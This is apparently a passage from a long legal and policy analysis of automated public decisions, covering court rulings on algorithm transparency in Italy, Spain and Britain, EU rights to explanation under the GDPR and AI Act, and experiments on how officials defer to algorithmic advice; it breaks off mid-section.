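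In April 2019 the court held that the algorithm had to be knowable. The ministry had to be able to disclose who created it, how they developed it, how it reached decisions, what priorities it followed and what data it used. The court treated the program as a rule written in an unusual language, so the ministry had to translate it into the underlying legal rule for citizens and judges to read. The fact that no one could understand how the posts had been assigned was enough to invalidate the procedure.

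This last point resembles the reasoning of the Houston judge who treated teachers' inability to check their scores as the injury itself. The Italian teachers did not have to find the bug first. (The Dutch court in the SyRI case likewise refused to uphold a system that the judges themselves could not examine.)

In December 2019 the Council of State added that a human must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also held that companies that supply tools for exercising public power accept a duty of transparency and therefore cannot plead confidentiality, so an Italian court would probably have rejected NEC's argument.

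A description of a program is useful only if it is accurate, and neither a teacher nor a judge can confirm its accuracy by reading it. A court in Rome had already faced this problem in 2017, when the ministry gave a teachers' union a description of a similar program for transfers. The court ordered the ministry to hand over the source code as well. A Spanish foundation needed seven years to win access to a program's source code.

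### The BOSCO case

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. El País' *El Gobierno ligará el bono social de la luz a la renta* (2026) reports that 1.72 million households receive the discount. People apply through an electricity supplier, which types their details into BOSCO, a government program that checks them against official records and returns a green or red flag.

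The supplier must follow the flag, but it doesn't learn why an application failed unless the program could not complete the check. This protects applicants' privacy, since an electricity company doesn't need to know that a customer is disabled or has suffered domestic violence. But the government gave applicants no other way to get the reasons. They could complain to a consumer office, but they wouldn't know which condition they had supposedly failed.

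Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors Spanish public bodies, asked the ministry in September 2018 for the program's specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply. Spain's Transparency Council, which handles complaints about access to information, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry gave Civio a description of what the program did and a set of test cases with expected results. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio reported errors in 2019 that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. Civio told the courts that the program refused some widows and asked large families for a consent that the law did not require.

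Two courts refused to release the code. They held that the state owned the copyright, and they accepted a government expert's warning that attackers might study the code for unknown weaknesses. The expert said attackers could then use these to reach tax and social security records or, as Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) recounts, to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The courts also called the program a mere tool, reasoning that the state's refusals had to comply with the law whatever software it used, and that a judge could check each one.

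Spain's Supreme Court reversed these decisions in *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025). It agreed that BOSCO was not itself a regulation and that copyright protected it. But Spanish law requires an authority to weigh interests such as copyright against the public's interest in the information, and to interpret exceptions to access narrowly. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators, which matters much less when the state writes a program to perform a public task. The court added that the state could reduce any remaining risk, for instance by forbidding Civio to share the code or use it for other purposes.

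The court could not reopen the finding that disclosing the code carried some security risk. It pointed out that disclosing any program's code carries some risk, so if that were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public system. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early. Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, even though that app handled sensitive data too. The government had not described the specific danger in BOSCO's case well enough to outweigh the public interest, particularly since it also described the program as merely auxiliary.

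The first court had thought that the documents Civio already had showed how the program worked and that it worked correctly. In the most important part of its ruling, the Supreme Court held that a functional explanation is not enough, because only the code allows someone to check exactly whether the program's instructions follow the law. This is surely right, since a specification describes what programmers were supposed to write, and Arkansas's care software worked differently from how officials believed it did. The court also noted that an error in an automated program multiplies, and that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs.

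Few applicants for an electricity discount could read the code, so the ruling helps them only if an organisation such as Civio reads it for them and reports what it finds. If the government imposed strict confidentiality, Civio might find an error but be unable to show other experts the lines that cause it. The court mentioned confidentiality only as one possible safeguard and did not order it.

BOSCO is also a rule-based system, so its code contains the rules that decide a case. The code of a learned model may reveal little without the trained weights and some information about the data. A court applying the same reasoning to such a model would have to order disclosure of more than source code.

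By the end of 2025 the government had still not delivered the code, according to Civio's review of the year, and the foundation planned to enforce the ruling in 2026. El País reports that in February 2026 the government announced an income test for all households, including large families, which currently qualify regardless of income. If the test is introduced, the ministry will have to alter the program, and an audit of the old version would not show that the new one was correct.

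### Who could have found the fault

These rulings set three standards of understanding, one each for the citizen, the authority and the outside expert. A standard is useful only if the person it empowers can find the fault, and whether they can depends on the fault. The German standard gives ordinary people the most, but that does not make it the most useful for every fault. The table applies the standards to three systems discussed earlier.

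| Fault | The person affected | The authority | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaged a year's income | Could find it with the formula and old payslips | Its lawyers already knew | Found it by early 2017 |
| Arkansas's software left out diabetes | Could not tell from her care hours | Could find it by working through cases by hand | Found it in court |
| Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged more women | Could not see it from her own case | Found it by comparing groups | Could find it with the city's figures |

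A claimant is best placed to notice that the authority has her wages wrong. The authority has the data to find a bias across thousands of files, but may prefer not to look. Outside experts have more reason to look, but they need access and funding. An authority that makes important decisions about individuals should probably have to meet all three standards, at least as far as giving the claimant a calculation she can check.

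In the Robodebt row, all three groups could find the fault, but the scheme still went on for years. English judges later considered a benefit rule that was also easy to understand, but unlike in Robodebt, the regulations did require the result.

### Two paydays in one month

Britain's Universal Credit works in monthly assessment periods, which start on the same date each month, depending on when the person first claimed. Employers report wages to the tax authority when they pay them, and the program adds up whatever arrived within the period. The government designed these rules so that a computer could calculate most awards without anyone asking what month the wages were for.

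Danielle Johnson, a single mother, received her wages on the last working day of each month, and her assessment period also began at the end of the month. Suppose one period runs from 28 February to 30 March 2019. She gets her February wages on 28 February and her March wages on Friday 29 March, because 31 March is a Sunday. The program counts both payments in that period and none in the next, which ends on 29 April, the day before her April payday.

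Claimants with children could earn a set amount, called the work allowance, before their benefit fell. They lost 63p of benefit for every pound of take-home pay above that amount. A claimant with no wages in one period could not carry the unused allowance over to another. The example below assumes wages of £1,000 a month, an allowance of £200 and a benefit of £1,500 before any reduction.

| | Wages counted | Wages above the allowance | Reduction | Benefit |
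|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | £1,000 | £800 | £504 | £996 |
| Month with two paydays | £2,000 | £1,800 | £1,134 | £366 |
| Month with no payday | £0 | £0 | £0 | £1,500 |

Over two ordinary months she would get £1,992. With the paydays bunched together she gets £1,866, although she has earned the same amount. The £126 loss is 63 per cent of the allowance she could not use. The loss recurs whenever a weekend or bank holiday moves her payday, and Johnson lost roughly £500 a year. Her benefit also swung by hundreds of pounds from month to month, which made it hard to pay rent and childcare on time.

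Johnson and three other single mothers took DWP to court. In 2019 the High Court ruled that DWP had misread its own regulations and should have looked at the month in which the wages were earned. The Court of Appeal disagreed in June 2020. It held that DWP had read the regulations correctly, so neither the program nor an official who followed them had made a mistake. A tribunal could not have helped either, as long as it had to apply the same regulations.

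The claimants won anyway, because the court found it irrational of the minister not to make an exception for people in their position. English judges seldom reach this conclusion about benefit rules, which involve political choices about money. But the loss depended only on how a claimant's payday fell in relation to the date of her claim. It affected many people, was easy to predict, and would keep recurring for as long as they stayed in the same job. It also discouraged some of them from working, when the benefit was supposed to encourage work.

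DWP argued that a system for millions of people needs clear rules, that any clear rule will disadvantage someone, and that an exception would require costly software changes or calculations by hand. These concerns are reasonable and would have justified a good deal of unfairness, but the court did not think they could justify this result, since an exception for monthly wages paid early because of a weekend or bank holiday would not have undermined the rest of the scheme. In November 2020 the government changed the regulations so that DWP could move one of two monthly wage payments into a different assessment period.

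*Johnson* has proved a narrow precedent. Sharon Pantellerisco, a carer and single mother, worked enough hours at the minimum wage that she would have escaped the cap on total benefits if her employer had paid her monthly. It paid her every four weeks, so in most assessment periods the program counted only four weeks' wages. These fell just below the threshold for a calendar month, and DWP capped her benefit. The High Court found this irrational too, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in October 2021 and let DWP keep the rule.

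## The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, a claimant who doesn't know how her benefit was calculated can turn to data protection law, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. That law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right to an explanation, along with duties to keep humans able to correct AI systems, but most of those duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

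### What the GDPR allows

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has legal effects.

The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits office will normally have to rely on the last exception, because claimants have no contract with it and cannot freely refuse consent when they need the money.

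Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. For decisions covered by Article 22, they can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The organisation has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. A German benefit claimant normally has one month to object to a decision, so she may have to object before she finds out what was wrong. Countries can restrict the right by law for reasons that include tax and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

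For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's introduction, which is not binding by itself. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on private credit scores have largely settled the question, and both apply to public authorities too.

### When a score counts as the decision

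A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after getting a negative report on her from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency estimates how likely someone is to repay based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. When OQ asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

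In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU rejected the argument that only the lender makes a decision when a credit agency supplies the score. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

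The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. A law that lifts the prohibition must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the decision. It must also require sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. This matters for benefit claimants because Article 22 itself lists the rights to human intervention and to challenge a decision only for decisions based on contract or consent.

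Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that it was not obvious that a SCHUFA score was a decision. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. In a dispute with a benefits office, the equivalent evidence would be how often officials depart from the score, which the office has but the claimant does not. Even a high rate of agreement would not necessarily show that officials defer to the score, since careful officials would often agree with an accurate model. The office could test this by hiding the score from some officials and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it.

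Australia's aged care algorithm would almost certainly meet the SCHUFA test if it operated in the EU, because assessors must accept the level it produces. The Dutch childcare model is a harder case because the officials who checked the applications it selected never saw its scores, so they could hardly have drawn on them when they refused a claim. A parent might instead argue that the selection was itself an automated decision, because it could delay her first payment by months. That argument is reasonable because the CJEU defines a decision broadly, though a court might answer that a delay affects her less than a refusal.

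### What an explanation must contain

The second case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

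An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK needed the data used to score her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check whether its account was true.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. They need this information to exercise their rights to give their views and contest the decision.

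The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The court held that sending only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. An organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For a credit profile like CK's, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A statement of the form "with X, the result would have been Y" is called a counterfactual.

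This differs from the Spanish ruling on BOSCO, which held that only source code would allow a proper check, but the two may well be compatible. An authority could owe source code to the foundation in the Spanish case, whose experts could audit a program for everyone, and a plain explanation to someone like CK, who needed to know why a company had turned her down.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law normally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such blanket exclusions. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted for comparison. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court never found out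 how COMPAS had taken his sex into account.

This compromise protects real secrets without letting a company judge its own claim to secrecy. However, a person may have to fight for years before anyone weighs the competing interests. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, but more than five years later the CJEU was still deciding what the company had to tell her. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, and someone who has lost her rent money can't wait.

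### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a city gives emergency grants to tenants who are likely to miss their rent, and a law lets a learned model decide alone. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will miss a payment within six months, and the city pays if the probability is at least 50 per cent. The model uses monthly income and savings, both in hundreds of euros, and the number of late rent payments in the past year:

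score = 4 − (0.3 × income) − (0.1 × savings) + (0.5 × late payments)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, so the model refuses anyone who scores below 0.

The city's records list one applicant with an income of €1,400, savings of €2,000 and two late payments. Her score is 4 − 4.2 − 2 + 1 = −1.2, which gives a probability of 23 per cent, and the model rejects her application. But €1,400 of the recorded savings belongs to her mother, who shares the account. With only her own savings of €600, she would score 0.2, which gives a probability of 55 per cent, and would receive the grant.

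| Explanation | What the city tells her | Enough by itself for the CJEU? | Useful for her appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | The two equations above | Probably not | Only if she also has the recorded facts and can do the calculation |
| Factor weights | Income −0.3 and savings −0.1 per €100, late payments +0.5 each | Probably not | Hardly, because the weights do not show which facts the city recorded |
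| Counterfactual | "With savings of €800 instead of €2,000, you would have received the grant" | Possibly | Yes, because it reveals the wrong figure and shows that correcting it could change the result |

The CJEU did not rule on a formula this short. If the city filled in the applicant's figures and added a sentence about each, a court might well accept the calculation as an explanation, because she could check it herself.

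The list of weights is the most misleading of the three. Her savings lowered her score by 2 points, while her late payments raised it by only 1, but she might assume that her savings hardly mattered because they have the smallest weight. The weight is small because the model counts savings in hundreds of euros. If it counted them in thousands, the weight would be −1 and every applicant would get the same result.

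### True explanations that do not help

The counterfactual helps the applicant only because the city chose to mention savings. It could have told her, just as truthfully, that she would have received the grant with an income of €1,000. Her recorded income is correct, so she would probably conclude that the refusal was correct too and give up. The city could also have told her that she would have qualified with five late rent payments instead of two. That is accurate about the model, but it is useless for an appeal and suggests that she should pay her rent late.

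The CJEU left national courts to decide when a counterfactual is enough, and did not specify which facts to vary. The safest practice would be to give a counterfactual for each important factor, next to the value on file. For this model that would take three lines. With dozens of factors, the city would have to select some, and it should probably favour facts that are often wrong in its records over those that changed the score most.

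A counterfactual also applies the model's rule without testing it. If the law required the city to ignore savings below €3,000, the model should not have counted this applicant's savings, and her probability would have been 69 per cent. A counterfactual about savings might alert her lawyer to this, but one about income would not. None of the three explanations can show whether 0.3 is a sensible weight for income. An expert would need to know what happened to many other tenants to judge that.

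If the city used a large neural network, it might take its explanations from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. The explanation would be easy to read but could name a factor that had little to do with the applicant's result. That would break the CJEU's rule that an explanation must describe what the organisation did, but the applicant would have no way of knowing. CK could tell that something was wrong only because the company's description of her as a good credit risk contradicted the refusal.

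### What the AI Act adds

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a caseworker considers the score along with other evidence and does not depend strongly on it. The AI Act covers many of these cases because it regulates the system itself, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Its strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by purpose, including public systems that assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, and some that are used in education, policing, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on benefits. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adding a human does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category under this draft.

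Article 13 of the Act requires the provider, usually the maker, to design the system so that the organisations using it can interpret its results, and to give them instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and risks. Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to oversee the system effectively. Those overseeing it should be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override a result, and stop the system.

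Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A benefits office must assign oversight to people who have support and "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. It must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. These duties address some of the failures in earlier cases, such as the one in Arkansas, where nurses had neither the authority to move anyone to another group nor an explanation of the algorithm.

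Article 86 of the AI Act gives the claimant her own right to an explanation. She can ask for one if a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the amended law, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

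Because of that last condition, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an essay asking what the new right would add to the GDPR. The right's main addition is probably that it covers decisions an official really makes, but with help from AI. It is less certain to help someone whom a model only selects for a check. If the official then refuses the claim because of a missing document, the authority can argue that the refusal was not based on the model's output.

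The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines to strengthen the right. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people should get explanations without having to ask, and that these should help them recognise breaches of the law, such as a lack of effective human oversight. BEUC also wants deployers to give prompt reasons if they refuse to explain. Automatic explanations would help claimants who don't know that AI was involved. But a letter that covered the system's purpose, the data, the reasoning and every possible breach could easily be too long to be useful. A claimant with a month to appeal first needs to know what facts were recorded about her, and a regulator is better placed to judge whether the oversight was effective.

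The Act's biggest limitation for public administration is its definition of AI. The definition covers systems that infer how to produce their results, but not programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Arkansas's flowchart would fall outside it, and lawyers could argue about whether it includes Idaho's very simple learned model. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers any automated decision about a person, however simple the program.

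### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | In force |
| AI Act Articles 13, 14 and 26, for new Annex III systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
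| The same articles, for public authorities' systems introduced before then | Authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |
| AI Act Article 86 | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but probably has little effect yet |
| Changes to the GDPR | Proposed |

The EU did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 mentions only the Annex III list, and that the system used in her case is on it. The Omnibus is a bigger obstacle, because it exempts operators of high-risk systems introduced before the high-risk rules begin, until the design changes significantly or, for public authorities, the 2030 deadline arrives. Every system now in use was introduced before those rules begin, so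 a claimant who wants an explanation today has a much better chance under the GDPR.

The EU says it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national bodies that will enforce the Act were not ready on time. This is a fair reason to postpone detailed design requirements, since providers might otherwise pay for changes and then have to redo them. It is a weaker reason to postpone Article 26, because a benefits office does not need a technical standard to train its caseworkers and give them the authority to disagree with a score. The delay also gives authorities an incentive to introduce systems before December 2027, because those systems would not have to comply until August 2030.

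The Omnibus changed two other rules that affect officials' understanding. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. Now they must only take measures to help staff learn about it, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU found the old duty too burdensome, especially for small firms, but that reason applies less to a national benefits agency.

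The other change should help authorities find bias. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if no other data would work. The Omnibus extends this permission, with strict safeguards, to the organisations that use such systems and to other AI systems. The example given in the Omnibus is risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences. A city that wanted to repeat Amsterdam's tests for other groups would now have a clearer legal basis.

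### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission published a separate proposal, called simply the Digital Omnibus, to amend the GDPR. The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, and to make clear that a contract can justify one even if a human could have made the decision. This would matter more to banks than to benefits offices, which would still need a law authorising their decisions.

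Changes to the right of access matter more to claimants. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* notes that the Commission wanted to protect organisations from abuse of this right. Its draft treated using the right for purposes other than protecting one's data as abuse. An authority could have tried to apply this to someone who wanted her file to win a benefits appeal. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that Uber drivers similarly used access requests to defend their rights at work, and that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would weaken employees' data protection.

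Member state governments agreed on a narrower version in October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it proved "an abusive intention", such as when someone sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. This would protect an office from a campaign of nuisance requests without threatening a claimant who is preparing an appeal. The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, according to The Paypers, so the final wording remains open.

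### Britain permits more and relies on safeguards

Britain has moved away from the prohibition that the CJEU found in Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or a specific law to automate a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. It still needs a lawful reason to use the data, and it must provide the safeguards in force since February 2026, including notice of the decision and human intervention on request.

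An authority cannot easily avoid these safeguards by having an official approve every result without looking, because the human involvement must be "meaningful". However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The right to information about the logic involved also remains. British courts may take the two CJEU rulings into account but do not have to follow them, because both came after Britain left the EU.

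The change matters less for benefits, because the Social Security Act 1998 had already allowed DWP to make benefit decisions by computer. It matters more for an authority with no such law. A council, for example, could now automate decisions on school transport applications under its existing powers, where it would previously have needed a law that authorised automation and provided safeguards.

The British approach has advantages. Most people would be glad if a program approved their application in seconds, and a ban that covers approvals as well as refusals can delay help to people who are clearly entitled to it. The EU's rule, like the French conditions on algorithms, can also lead authorities to add a nominal human check, which costs money and makes the decision look more careful than it was.

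Its weakness is that people have to read the notice, suspect a mistake and ask for a human before the deadline passes. Many of Idaho's disabled participants could not read their notices, and Robodebt's victims often paid debts they did not owe. The EU's requirement of a specific law gives some protection to people who never complain, because a parliament has at least one chance to ask what the system does and who will check it. Parliaments can still miss problems, as Australian senators found out after overlooking the effect of the aged care rules.

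A government could combine the two approaches by letting programs approve claims freely but requiring specific authorisation, and a written explanation that includes the recorded facts, before a program may refuse or reduce a claim. The extra work would then fall on the decisions most likely to cause hardship. This would not be enough for claimants who are approved for too little support. They would need the same explanation, and an official who could correct the award on request.

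## Whether officials can correct a system they are told to oversee

Laws on automated decisions often rely on an official to catch the system's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can override them. Australian law, by contrast, bars aged care assessors from changing the level the system assigns. The power to override a system offers little protection if officials usually accept wrong results, or if they introduce more errors than they correct. Psychologists have studied for decades how pilots and doctors use automated advice, but experiments with public officials are much more recent.

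### Deference that follows stereotypes

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes the design, in which participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. They read a personnel officer's written evaluation of each teacher and saw a number predicting how well the teacher would perform. Some participants learned that an algorithm had produced the number, and others that a person had. The first group did not follow the number more often than the second, which suggests that people do not defer to a prediction simply because it comes from a computer.

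In the second experiment, the teacher with the lowest score had a traditionally Moroccan name for some participants and a Dutch name for the rest. Participants were more likely to follow the low score if the name was Moroccan, whether the score came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The power to override can therefore add to discrimination, because officials may override low scores more often for people with Dutch names.

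The third experiment used civil servants. They were less likely to follow the number if they thought it came from an algorithm, and they did not show the selective pattern. The childcare benefits scandal had been widely reported shortly before, and the researchers think it had made officials wary. That is plausible, but it makes the result a poor guide to how officials elsewhere would behave, or how Dutch officials will behave once the scandal is less fresh in their minds.

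These experiments also tested whether people accept advice more readily from computers than from experts, which is a narrower question than whether they trust algorithms too much. Someone who accepts bad advice equally from both would show no automation bias on this measure.

Older research, mostly outside government, found more deference. A 2012 review of 74 papers, cited by Kazim and Tomlinson, concluded that automation bias was fairly robust across fields. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their participants had little experience of AI, whereas pilots use reliable automation every day. If so, deference may grow as officials get used to these tools. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports a survey in which over 60 per cent of US federal judges had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so at least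 weekly.

### What judges do with risk scores

Judges have used risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, reports that judges who received recommendations from one such tool, the PSA, followed them 70 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent shows that they felt free to disagree, and several other studies in the review also found frequent overrides. The 70 per cent figure does not measure deference, because the judges would have made many of the same decisions without the tool.

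Officials who often override an algorithm do not necessarily make better decisions than it would. One 2025 study in the review found that a subset of judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, which implies that the others did not. In Kentucky, according to Kazim and Tomlinson, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation and impose harsher bail conditions if the defendant was black than if he was white and otherwise similar. This was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, but individual judges also departed from it more often for black defendants at moderate risk. Participants in the Dutch experiment similarly treated the teacher with a Moroccan name differently.

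### Caseworkers with a chatbot of known accuracy

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) later tested advice from language models on 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, apparently from a chatbot, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 per cent.

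The control group answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, answered 76 per cent correctly. These caseworkers would have scored about 20 points higher if they had copied every suggestion.

For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions.

| Question | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
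|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The caseworkers therefore trusted the chatbot both too much and too little. On easy questions, most of them knew the answer but abandoned it when the chatbot suggested a wrong one. On hard questions, nearly a third of their answers were wrong even when the chatbot suggested the right one. They could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and this share hardly varied with the chatbot's quality.

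Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the first row of the table is the least certain. Caseworkers in an office could also open the policy manual, which would probably help them more than anything in the experiment did.

### Law students with citations to the file

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues obtained better results with an assistant that showed its evidence (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). In American debt cases, a court can rule for the creditor by default if the debtor doesn't respond, but it should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers examined 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects so serious that the court should have refused, and another 10 per cent should have led to a smaller award.

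In one experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each. Half the case reviews came from students who worked alone, and half from students who had an assistant built on a language model. The assistant judged whether each requirement was met and quoted the passage or table it relied on, and students could open the original page to check. The assisted students were right on about 94 per cent of requirements, compared with 88 per cent for the others, and spent 26 per cent less time on each.

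The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students would have spotted. They did slightly better than the assistant would have done alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Unlike the caseworkers, the students did not make a good system much worse.

The citations probably explain part of this. Checking a cited page for the date of the last payment takes seconds, while the caseworkers could check the chatbot's answer only against their memory. But the researchers did not test the same assistant without citations, and the students also had training, the full file, a checklist and up to ten minutes for each case, compared with about four for the court's own lawyers.

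*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in how to use it, the assistant with general training on technology and law, or general training alone. Beforehand, only about a quarter of the judges had ever used a language model, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Training specific to the assistant made judges more likely to adopt it. Greater use may help in a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, but it does not necessarily make judges better at noticing the assistant's mistakes.

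### Why officials accept wrong results

Officials may defer to a system because they trust it too much, and explaining the system to them can increase that trust. In a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, which Kazim and Tomlinson describe, people initially trusted an automated aid, then came to distrust even a reliable one after they saw it make mistakes. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, people trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. A record of how often the system had been wrong in similar cases would help an official more than a reassuring account of how it works.

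Lack of time has an effect of its own. Kazim and Tomlinson report that people with too much to do may rely on a system even if they don't particularly trust it. The Los Angeles lawyers have to verify more than a dozen requirements in their four minutes, and the research assistants who audited the same kind of file took 14. An explanation helps here only if checking it is quicker than doing the work again. A quotation with a page number passes that test. Three paragraphs of reasoning may not, because the official has to read them and then still find the page. (Too little work can also cause deference, apparently because people stop paying attention.)

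An explanation helps most directly when officials lack information, as the Dutch officials who checked childcare claims did. But Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people accept more wrong answers, while explanations that let people check the evidence could reduce the problem. An explanation also covers only what the system considered. If the system's data doesn't show that a man's daughter has moved away and can no longer help him wash, an official can find out by talking to him.

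Some authorities require officials to justify every departure from the system's recommendation, but not their agreement with it. A busy official can therefore accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to override it. An explanation of the recommendation may give her something to write, but it doesn't remove the extra work. The authority could remove much of this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

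Of the reasons officials defer to a tool, fear of blame is the hardest to address with information. If a judge releases a man whom the tool rated as high risk and he robs someone, everyone can see that she ignored a warning. If she detains a man who would have harmed nobody, no one will know. A written explanation of the high score may frighten her more, because the file would then list the reasons she disregarded. Her superiors could help by judging her on all her overrides together instead of on the one that went wrong.

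### When review lowers accuracy

Even a conscientious reviewer can make results worse if the system is usually right. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. Officials review them all and correct 40 per cent of the 50 mistakes, which is 20 cases. They also wrongly change 4 per cent of the 950 right results, which is 38 cases. That leaves 932 right, so the review lowers accuracy from 95 to 93.2 per cent. The officials are ten times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one, but they still add more mistakes than they correct because right results outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

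Review raises accuracy only if

c × (1 − a) > w × a

where a is the share of results the system gets right, c is the share of its mistakes that officials correct, and w is the share of right results that they wrongly change. The table changes one number at a time.

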